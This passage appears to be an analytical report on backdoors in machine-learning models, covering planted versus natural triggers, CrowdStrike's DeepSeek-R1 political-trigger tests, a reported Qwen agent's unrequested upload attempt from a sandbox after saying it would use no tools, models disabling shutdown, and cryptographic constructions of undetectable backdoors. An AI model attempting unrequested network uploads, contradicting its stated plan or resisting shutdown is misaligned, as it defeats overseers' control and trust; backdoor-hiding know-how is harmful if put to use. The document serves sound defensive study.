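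These triggers came from an optimisation procedure that searches for them. Such a search will probably find some trigger in any model, so finding one this way is weak evidence of sabotage. The same trigger would be far more suspicious if it had appeared in a stranger's messages to the model before anyone ran a search.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a planted trigger is indistinguishable in principle from an ordinary feature of the data without some assumption about what clean data looks like. They planted a backdoor by adding hats to training pictures of cats, after which a hat on other pictures pushed the model towards "cat". They also showed that a picture of a tennis ball had a similar effect in a model trained on unaltered data. They assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and a detector they built on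 this assumption worked against a range of standard attacks. An investigator can make progress with such an assumption, but has to defend it.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examines models from a US government research agency's contest to detect sabotaged models. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The paper's method checks whether a trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two categories being confused. In one clean model, a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify hummingbirds as juncos. That trigger is natural because it resembles features that distinguish the two birds, whereas a planted trigger such as a purple polygon on a road sign has nothing to do with what distinguishes one sign from another.

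The method removed 78–100% of an existing scanner's false alarms, so the model itself can contain useful evidence about whether somebody planted a trigger. But it also increased missed backdoors by up to 30% by mistaking planted triggers for natural ones, an error that helps the attacker. Planted and natural triggers can also differ in who can use them. Anybody may find and exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors constructed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) require a secret key.

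For the language models behind chatbots, the closest parallel comes from *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of standard questions. But when the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were harmful or hostile. The model had linked fish with bad behaviour in general, even though none of the recipes had taught it how to answer someone who was bored on a trip.

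In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. After this training, GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22.3% when told to format its answers as Python code. The researchers chose the harmful examples themselves but did not intend code formatting to become a trigger, so the result was only partly an accident. They add that harmful examples could reach real training data "accidentally or through poisoning", which is a realistic version of the thought experiment about the two developers.

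### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The cause is still in dispute for one widely used model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the model's instructions, most of which described a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person also graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the automatic grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

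With no trigger words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's own app might apply, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

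CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to follow this rule might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that association might then have had an unintended effect on its code.

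The company had earlier offered other possibilities. When the press reported its first results in September 2025, TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* listed among them deliberate sabotage and the innocent theory that code from some regions is worse, so the model learned to write worse code for them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, put the November results in the context of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-written incident record, calls the intent "speculative".

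DeepSeek's weaker code for projects linked to Islamic State is evidence against a plot to harm Beijing's opponents. In September, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported that the share of flawed code rose from about 23% to more than 42% for these projects. Almost every government treats Islamic State as a terrorist organisation, so a general association between disapproved names and bad work explains the rise better than deliberate targeting of China's political enemies would.

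The effect on code may also not be real. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, the gap of about 8 percentage points has a standard error of nearly 4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 1.4% of the time. Among 120 versions with no real effect, we would expect one or two to do as badly as the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike reported significant results for several words on the same political theme, which are harder to attribute to chance, but it did not publish the figure for every version. Uren (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that comparison figures for other models were also missing. Without them, we cannot tell whether the same words would make any model's code worse.

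In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz reported trying to reproduce the result with a colleague. They compared two of the trigger phrases with a control on 20 tasks, five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. A separate test on 282 samples, graded by a conventional code checker instead of a language model, also found none. They warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experimental design and that they had no security background.

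The failed replication is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it appears. Its grader judged 85% of the code vulnerable even without trigger words, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test, so the two teams were evidently measuring different things, and trigger words had little room to raise the rate. With 100 answers per phrase, a gap as large as CrowdStrike's would have reached statistical significance only a little more than a quarter of the time. The test on 282 samples had a better chance of detecting it.

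The effect on code is unconfirmed, and if it exists, the most likely cause is an unintended link. An attacker would gain only about eight extra flawed programs in every hundred and would still have to find them. But a saboteur who cared about deniability might want an effect this weak, so its weakness doesn't rule out sabotage. The refusals may well be deliberate even if the insecure code is not, because they are frequent and DeepSeek had an obvious legal reason to train for them.

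### Which evidence separates which explanations

Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a model is itself pursuing a hidden aim, and their method also applies to backdoors. *Model Incrimination* recommends listing the possible causes of a suspicious action and then testing them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled their shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. They stopped once the researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the task, so the models had only been confused. An investigator can likewise test a suspected trigger by changing one thing at a time, for instance by replacing the town with a neighbouring one.

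| Evidence | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability across varied requests | Random error from the other three explanations | Which of the three it is |
| Specificity: similar words have no effect | A broad unintended link from an artefact or a planted backdoor | Artefact or backdoor, since glitch tokens are just as specific |
| Usefulness to an attacker | Most artefacts from a planted backdoor | Useful accidents, such as natural backdoors |
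| Presence in earlier versions | Causes at one stage of training from causes at another | Whether the change at that stage was deliberate |
| Training records | An artefact, an unintended link and a planted backdoor from one another, if the records are complete | Who planted it |

A trigger's specificity is weaker evidence about whether a behaviour was planted than it seems, because Microsoft found that fragments of a planted trigger often work too. A behaviour that responds to a whole family of phrases may therefore still be a backdoor.

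Comparing versions of a model shows an investigator where to look for the cause of a behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of mostly Western models, while those from the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Something about the hosting probably caused this, but the comparison does not show whether Amazon had changed the weights, the instructions or something else. Comparing R1 with earlier checkpoints from the same training run would be more informative, because if the behaviour is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, the cause lies in what the developer did between them.

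Training records are the best evidence of whether a behaviour was planted. For a glitch token, they would show that the string almost never appears in the training data. An unintended link should trace back to many ordinary examples from unrelated sources, while a planted backdoor should trace back to a batch of examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour and have no other purpose. However, an attacker who controls the records can falsify them, and a developer may have discarded them. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can do this check.

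## The Qwen upload attempt of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Some people suspected a backdoor, and others thought the behaviour was left over from training. Unlike the dispute over DeepSeek-R1, this one started from a recorded incident that outsiders could replay, and over the next two weeks at least six groups replayed it or looked for similar behaviour. Their results favour an accident of training, but Alibaba holds the records that could confirm this.

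### What happened in the test

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that it has 125 billion weights, of which only 6 billion are active at a time. By late October, users had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

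Cohere ran the model as an agent that could execute commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no route to the internet. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule to detect when somebody uses curl, a common tool for transferring data, to download malware into a temporary folder and then runs it.

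Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string with curl to an Alibaba Cloud bucket, a named storage area that a customer rents, but the sandbox blocked the upload. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model checked whether the upload had worked.

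Some of these steps resemble the attack in the task, which involved the same folder and tool. A model that was confused about whether to describe the attack or act it out might well behave like this. Such confusion would not explain why it uploaded something, when the malware in the task is downloaded, or why it chose Beijing. KIberblick, citing The Register, says the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which suggests confusion at least as much as concealment.

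Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) repeats Cohere's estimate that there could be up to 100 attempts a week at a service whose agents take 10 million actions in that time. This upper limit assumes that other people's tasks would provoke the behaviour as often as Cohere's did. If the measured rate rests on one upload in about 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 million.

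The clean re-run is evidence against a reliable trigger in the wording of the task. If such a trigger worked 97% of the time, like the golden star in the picture-sorter example, the second run would have had only a 3% chance of going normally. The re-run is weak evidence against a trigger that seldom works, and it does not rule out a trigger in the text the model wrote before the upload, since that text differs from run to run.

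### What Cohere claimed, and its interest in the matter

Cohere claimed that the attempt had happened without any help from its researchers, and that the request would have reached the server from a developer's laptop with normal network access. It said the behavior could be deliberate or a leftover from training, such as data from the training environments that nobody had cleaned out. It did not claim that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which explanation was right.

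Constantin quotes Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". His co-founder Ivan Zhang was more cautious. He told TechCrunch that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation" and that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

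Cohere had a commercial reason to publicise the incident. It sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, so it gains if they distrust free Chinese ones. Its post promoted those models and asked governments to clarify their restrictions on Chinese AI (see the section on tracing). According to Bot Mutiny, the test came from Cohere Cyber, a business Cohere was setting up around its planned acquisition of the security firm AISLE. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reported that within hours developers and researchers on X were calling the experiment limited, flawed and compromised by a conflict of interest.

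This interest is a good reason to doubt how Cohere framed the incident, but a weaker reason to doubt that it happened. Cohere published the trace, a step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did, along with a script for testing the model. Cohere would have taken a considerable risk by inventing the incident, because anyone can download the model and test it.

Alibaba did not respond at first. Reuters tried to reach it outside business hours on 26 October without success, and by the following day the company had not answered VentureBeat or The Register.

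Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, argues that people conflated four questions: whether the model started the action, how it came to choose the destination, whether any data left, and whether anybody intended it. Most of the follow-up studies address only one or two of these.

### Did the model start the upload by itself?

The main evidence for the upload attempt is Cohere's trace. Critics called this evidence thin because Cohere had published only one such trace, and it stops before the result of the command. Their criticism of Cohere's later experiments was stronger. Those experiments used prefilling, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer and the model continues it. Cohere gave the model the beginning of the trace and part of a command, and collected hundreds of continuations at each step.

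In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an internal address where cloud servers get temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, but acknowledged that the sandbox contained no keys and that the behavior did not prove intent.

Cohere then extended the unfinished command with an option that saves a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files for users.

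The rise in watchlist hosts looks alarming, but most of it follows from the rise in web addresses. A command to save a download is unfinished without an address, so the model supplied one. If watchlist hosts appeared only in continuations that had a web address, their share of those continuations was:

**before: 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%, after: 23 / 92 = 25%**

The added option therefore made the model 23 times as likely to write an address, but only twice as likely to choose a watchlist host when it did. The critics were right that prefilling steered the model, and the 23% does not show how often Qwen contacts such hosts unprompted. Cohere's script also only has the model continue the text from a point shortly before the address, and does not run any commands.

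*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the Israeli security company Check Point, describes replays of the incident that showed how sensitive the model is to small changes in the text before a command. One set of replays started at the step where the model had checked for transfer tools. Swapping the order of two tool names, curl and wget, changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. A planted instruction to upload files would not obviously depend on the order of that list, although planted triggers can be fragile too. Wes points out that Check Point acknowledged a limit of its replays, which all began after the model had started a tool call (a request to run a command). They therefore do not measure how often a model that has just received the task would get that far.

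The most direct attempt to reproduce the upload came from the research site sai.science, which ran Qwen models as agents in a sandbox, published every run, and recorded no uploads in 170 runs. This may be weak evidence against Cohere, because uploads could be too rare to appear in that many runs. If each run contained 50 calls (an invented figure), there would be 8,500 calls in total, and at a rate of 1 upload per 100,000 calls, the chance of seeing any would be only about 8%. The rerun does show that uploads are not common. If they occurred in more than about 1.7% of runs like these, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one in 170 runs.

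The rerun did reproduce the broader behavior of making up web addresses, which occurred in 5 of 20 runs with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 3 of 20 with a smaller related model, Qwen3.8-27B. A few of the resulting requests targeted an Alibaba host. Nobody had supplied the start of a command, so the model can evidently start an unrequested network call by itself, although an unrequested upload has been observed only once.

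Outsiders could investigate that observation further without waiting for it to happen again. Cohere published the trace as a sequence of tokens. Anybody can feed this sequence to the open weights and calculate the probability that the model gives to each next token. The most informative value would be:

**P(model begins a tool call | task and reasoning up to that point)**

If the probability were 30%, the reasoning that led up to the call would be what needs explaining, whereas at one in a million the call itself would look like a random error. The calculation would cover only this one path to an upload, but unlike the replays, it would start before the tool call.

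### Where the Beijing address came from

A backdoor built to steal data needs somewhere to send it. Check Point tested whether the model had a fixed destination by replaying the recorded command 64 times, letting the model continue from a point after the test string and before the address. The model produced 52 different host names. Some looked like names of machines on a local network, and some were invalid.

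The 64 replays produced 52 different host names, so no name can have appeared in more than 13 of the replays, or about 20%. A backdoor that reliably sent data to one server would have produced that server's name in nearly every replay. The 52 names may represent fewer providers, however, because a cloud provider can give each customer's bucket its own host name. The script that Cohere released had produced a similar mixture, including placeholders and hosts at Amazon and Microsoft, but the host that the model generated most often was at Alibaba Cloud.

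Since mid-September, users running Qwen3.8 models as agents had noticed requests to an Alibaba Cloud host that their instructions did not mention. The developer of a tool for blocking these requests examined 187 of them from controlled tests and found none whose address had appeared earlier in the conversation. The address, and with it the preference for Alibaba, must therefore have come from the weights rather than the tasks.

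Two comparisons with older models indicate when the behaviour entered the Qwen models. In one, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched the traces from its own tests for the Alibaba domain. It found requests to the proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. An advantage of using old traces is that nobody had designed the tests to provoke the behaviour, but a model might have the behaviour and not show it because its tasks gave it little reason to fetch anything.

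Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, avoided that problem by giving different models the same kind of unfinished command. It repeated Cohere's prefilling under varied prompts and collected 93,000 completions. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of the 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, or about 0.8%, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. At the same rate, an older model would have produced the address about 250 times in 31,000 completions, so chance cannot account for the difference. Like Cohere's figures, the 0.8% applies only when a model is continuing a partly written command.

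Something therefore changed between the older versions and Qwen3.8. The made-up addresses contained dates, and Vals AI saw in them a clue to what had changed. The dates fell in a period when the models may have been going through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If Alibaba ran these tasks on its own cloud, the models would have seen many genuine addresses of this kind and may have learned that requests to them worked. KIberblick says many observers consider this the obvious explanation. It fits the dates and the comparison of versions, but Alibaba has published nothing that confirms where or how it ran the training.

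A further comparison, on the blog int8, tested whether a developer's own cloud service matters by having four models each complete a web address after curl 100,000 times. Qwen3.5-9B, an older and smaller Alibaba model, named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B, whose Chinese developer has no cloud service of its own. A Chinese origin therefore does not by itself explain the habit. But the same Qwen model named a server belonging to OpenAI about as often as it named Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba presumably did not want it to send data to an American competitor. Common addresses in the training data would explain why the model named both companies' servers.

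The int8 blog counted any mention of Alibaba Cloud, while Zenity looked for the particular address at issue in October. This explains why int8 found Alibaba addresses in an older Qwen model and Zenity did not. Qwen models seem to have contained general information about Alibaba's cloud for some time, and the 3.8 versions also acquired a specific address.

The two American models in the int8 test mostly wrote "example.com", an address reserved for documentation. Their developers may have filtered real addresses out of the training data or trained the models to use placeholders, and the test cannot distinguish the two. The test also weakens the suspicion about access keys. Only 226 completions contained the internal address from which cloud servers fetch those keys. Even if one model wrote all 226, that is under 0.3% of its completions, compared with Cohere's 23% to 36%. Most of that gap must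 come from the text that Cohere supplied or from the difference between the models.

### Whether any data left

No data left Cohere's sandbox, which had no outside connection. Even on an open network, the upload would have carried only a placeholder string, and it might have failed. VentureBeat looked for the destination bucket after Cohere's announcement and did not find it, but it is unknown whether the bucket existed at the time of the test.

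The risk to other users depends on what the requests contain. Forum AI, which ran the most detailed study of the behaviour, gave Qwen3.8-27B tasks in a sandbox and returned a fake refusal when the model tried to open a web page. In 74 of 512 runs, or 14.5%, the model then tried to reach the Alibaba proxy. All 74 addresses followed one memorised pattern, that of a "signed" storage link, which normally contains a code granting temporary access to a file. None contained any part of the address of the page the model had tried to open.

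The requests to Alibaba are close to useless for stealing data. The host's owner does learn from a request that gets out which network address it came from and when, and if the host answered, its owner could feed the agent any text. In the same 512 runs, the model also sent the full address of the page it was reading, 47 times, to a public service that fetches pages for agents and is unconnected to Alibaba. This is the larger leak for a company worried about confidentiality, but it attracted far less attention than those requests.

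These results come from a smaller model than the one Cohere tested, and they concern a request to fetch a page, provoked by a refusal. The 14.5% therefore can't be used to estimate how often Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would try to upload a file.

The requests users had been noticing since September are harder to assess, because some of their agents presumably had normal internet access. The users' own network logs would show what was sent, but only Alibaba's server logs could show what arrived and whether anybody used it.

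### Whether anyone intended it

The incident looked like a plot mostly because of the statement that the model would use no tools. Reuters used the word "secretly" in its headline. An agent that writes one thing and does another might be hiding a purpose or might just be inconsistent, and Forum AI's study offers some evidence about which is more likely.

The model contacted the Alibaba proxy in 74 runs, and its reasoning did not mention Alibaba, Alibaba's cloud service or the bucket's name in any of them. It planned to try a cache (a stored copy of the page) in about 30 of these runs and a mirror (a duplicate site) in about 30 more, and it referred to a proxy in general terms in ten. The address appeared only when the model wrote the command.

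Forum AI then looked for the neurons responsible and switched them off at different moments. Switching them off while the model was reasoning made no clear difference. The model contacted the proxy in 17 of 128 runs, compared with 14 without any intervention. Switching them off while the model was writing the address stopped the requests entirely. Alibaba was therefore apparently missing from the reasoning because the model had not yet settled on an address, not because it was concealing one. The experiment covers only the neurons that Forum AI identified, and others could carry a plan. It also tests only the choice of address, while the contradiction in Cohere's trace was about whether to use tools at all.

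Forum AI's finding is evidence against a scheming model, but it does not clear the developer. A person could deliberately train a model to write a certain address in certain circumstances, and the model's internals might look the same, with nothing about the address in its reasoning and a learned address appearing at the moment of writing.

The upload and the wider habit of sending requests to the proxy should be considered separately against the four explanations in the previous section. The upload occurred once and could be a random error. The requests can't be random errors, because they recurred in several laboratories, were specific to certain versions and became frequent when a page was refused. That leaves an artefact, an unintended link or a planted backdoor. An unintended link fits best. The model appears to have learned in training that a certain kind of address helps when a download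 fails, and to apply this even where the address is no use. This explanation fits the dates and the memorised pattern, and it accounts for why the requests carry nothing worth stealing.

Most of those who examined the evidence reached a similar conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported that researchers "quickly dismissed" the idea of espionage and blamed messy training environments. It also described a sceptic who went through Cohere's traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Wes also thought the evidence supported an unsafe attempt but did not prove a backdoor, and advised against giving the model broad autonomy until somebody had investigated further. That advice applies whatever the intent, because an agent that uploads files without being asked is dangerous.

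If Alibaba had planted the behaviour, it could have denied intent very plausibly, because an innocent explanation was available at once and even its accuser offered it. But the features that make this explanation convincing also make the behaviour nearly worthless to an attacker. The upload occurred less than once in 100,000 calls and carried a test string, and the bucket may not have existed. A backdoor that reliably sent valuable files to one working address would have been much harder to explain away.

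Users spotted the proxy requests in ordinary use, and Cohere noticed the upload because it kept a record of blocked calls. Neither had to find anything in the weights first. Any backdoor that steals data over a network risks being detected this way when it is used, just as an implant in code does. A backdoor that only made a model write faulty code would not create network traffic that could expose it.

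Alibaba could less easily deny authorship. It was the natural suspect from the start because it had trained the model and the address pointed to its own cloud. This does not prove that Alibaba was responsible, since anybody can rent a bucket from Alibaba Cloud, and an outsider could have put such addresses into text that Alibaba later collected.

The evidence that could decide the matter is mostly in private hands:

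| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks and network set-up from reinforcement learning | Whether Qwen3.8 models routinely used these addresses in training | Alibaba |
| Checkpoints between Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8 | The stage of training at which the habit appeared | Alibaba |
| Registration and access logs for the bucket and the proxy | Whether the bucket existed, who controlled it and what arrived | Alibaba's cloud division |
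| Internal tests and messages | Whether anyone knew of the behaviour, measured it or wanted it | Alibaba |
| Complete logs of Cohere's evaluation | How many calls and how many uploads the reported rate rests on | Cohere |

The training set-up would be the most useful of these. If thousands of practice tasks had fetched files through the same proxy, that would largely explain the upload attempt. Only internal messages would be direct evidence of intent, and they are the least likely to become public. Alibaba could release a selection of its records, but outsiders would have to trust the suspect's own account of what it had left out. The checkpoints would require less trust, because researchers could run them and see for themselves when the addresses start to appear.

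## Why weights cannot be reviewed like code

The deniability argument assumes that nobody can review weights the way a programmer reviews code. This is largely true, and cryptographers have proved that no practical test could find certain backdoors. But the proofs cover unusual kinds of model and are mostly useful to an attacker who controls the training. In some settings a defender can also remove a backdoor without finding it.

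### From reviewing code to reviewing weights

A reviewer can read a program's instructions, compare the program with an earlier version, rebuild it from source, and search it for patterns from past attacks.

Reading is the hardest of these to do with weights. The Alignment Research Center offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as hard test cases for understanding a model completely. The networks do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence (Hilton, 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*). The largest network that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, according to a summary of the release (4o4-ai, *AlgZoo*), whereas language models have billions.

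Code review doesn't require complete understanding, though, since hardly anyone fully understands a large program. To find a backdoor, a reviewer only needs to notice one part that doesn't belong. The AI agents in Microsoft's research did this by identifying the few neurons that somebody had edited. Even in code, reading the source would not have been enough to find either SUNBURST or the XZ backdoor.

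Comparing two versions of a model's weights is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. Subtracting one checkpoint from another gives an exact list of the weights that changed. If somebody edited a few neurons after training, the list is short and shows an investigator where to look. Fine-tuning can shift nearly every weight slightly, so the list can cover almost the whole model. A programmer can read each changed line of code and ask what it is for, but a single weight that has gone from 0.0132 to 0.0129 has no purpose of its own.

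Training starts from random numbers, and *Model Zoos* (2022) explains that different starting numbers lead to different weights even with the same data and design. A defender therefore cannot check a model for tampering by retraining it and comparing the files, because they will differ even if nobody tampered with the original. A developer could record every random choice to make the run repeatable, but outsiders would also need the training data and enough computing power to repeat it.

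Malware scanners look for instructions that have appeared in earlier attacks. Weights have no real equivalent of these instructions, because the same behaviour can take many numerical forms. The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the layer does, as long as their connections move with them, so a layer of ten can be written in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Detectors for neural backdoors therefore have to look for side effects, such as odd responses or odd statistics in the weights.

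### What "undetectable" means

People often call a backdoor undetectable when the detectors they tried have missed it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* warns that this standard leads to a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders, and defines undetectability to also cover detectors nobody has invented yet.

Imagine an honest training procedure and another that plants a backdoor. A test, D, receives a model from one of them and either flags it or lets it pass. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D:

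**|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model)| is negligible**

The definition uses the difference between the probabilities of flagging a backdoored model and a clean one because a test that flags every model catches every backdoor but can't tell the two apart. If half of all models are backdoored, a test whose two probabilities differ by a is right with probability at most 1/2 + a/2. With a difference of one in a billion, it would be right at most 50.00000005% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

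"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. Both terms describe what happens as n grows, so the definition alone isn't enough to work out how large a model must be before the guarantee matters in practice.

Detection also depends on what the examiner can see. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and observe outputs, like a customer of a company that keeps its model private. With white-box access, the examiner also has the weights, as anyone does with an open-weight model. An attacker will find it much harder to make a backdoor undetectable when the examiner has white-box access.

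Most of the proofs give computational guarantees, which means that telling backdoored models from honest ones would take an impractical amount of computing. Under a statistical guarantee, which is stronger, honest and backdoored training produce nearly the same distribution of models, so even unlimited computing power would barely help. If the two distributions are within 1% of each other, no test can flag backdoored models at a rate more than one percentage point above its rate for honest ones.

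### What cryptographers have proved

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it, and it sells these alterations as a service.

If the bank has only black-box access, the firm can backdoor any classifier in a way the bank can't detect. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody without the key could find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But the firm has to add machinery to the model, and the paper's construction isn't designed to hide it from somebody who inspects the weights. An inspector who found it would have strong evidence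 of intent, because ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it. This backdoor is closer to the explicit path that Thomas and Francillon look for in software than to a deniable flaw.

The paper proves undetectability against a bank with white-box access for only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points in a random graph that somebody has secretly connected to one another.

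In both cases the firm follows the agreed training procedure on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the bank repeated the training with the firm's random numbers, it would get the same model, including the backdoor. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the danger comes from numbers that look arbitrary. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or have several servers generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. It would still need proof that the firm had used them, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training. Controlling the random numbers also doesn't help a bank that is paying for expertise, because the firm then chooses the training procedure too.

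In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the lattice-based version for its simple type of model. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but the paper does not reproduce the argument that detection is hard.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general. The result holds only if honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, which means rewriting them so that they give the same answers but nobody can understand how. The proof needs a powerful form of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. The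 paper describes its constructions as "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls this form of obfuscation impractical. If most developers release their models without obfuscating them, an obfuscated model would attract suspicion before anyone had looked for a backdoor.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee of undetectability for networks with many layers. The guarantee requires that the first layer compress the input using fixed random weights, that the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. The language models behind chatbots normally learn their first layer, so they don't meet these conditions.

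The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues makes a network give unusually similar outputs for certain pairs of quite different inputs. In a small demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the network's outputs for a picture and its altered version were much closer than those for two ordinary pictures of boots. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this kind, and the attacker's advantage is being able to produce them at will. An examiner with unlimited computing power could therefore find a pair and still not know whether anybody had planted it.

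The key can also incriminate the attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it can serve as proof of who trained the model, since nobody else could compute it in a reasonable time. If investigators found the key in a firm's files, the firm would have to explain how it got there.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to modern image classifiers, but it only conjectures that the result is undetectable.

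| Result | Models covered | What the examiner sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, black-box | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| The same paper, white-box | Two simple kinds of network with one random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems, or finding planted cliques, are hard |
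| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that honest developers also obfuscate | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Weights | None, but stopping others from finding such pairs requires hard lattice problems |

### How far the theorems carry

None of these white-box theorems covers an ordinary language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives part of the reason. The 2022 proof compares the backdoored weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution that a trained model's weights come from. Defenders therefore also lack an exact description of what weights without a backdoor should look like.

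The theorems also apply to an attacker who is poorly placed to deny responsibility. Their backdoors require control over the training or the finished model, so the attacker with the strongest mathematical protection is the firm that trained the model, which is also the first suspect if anyone notices the behaviour. An anonymous outsider who scatters poisoned text across the web is harder to trace but has no such guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* says that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, because existing methods can pick up their statistical traces.

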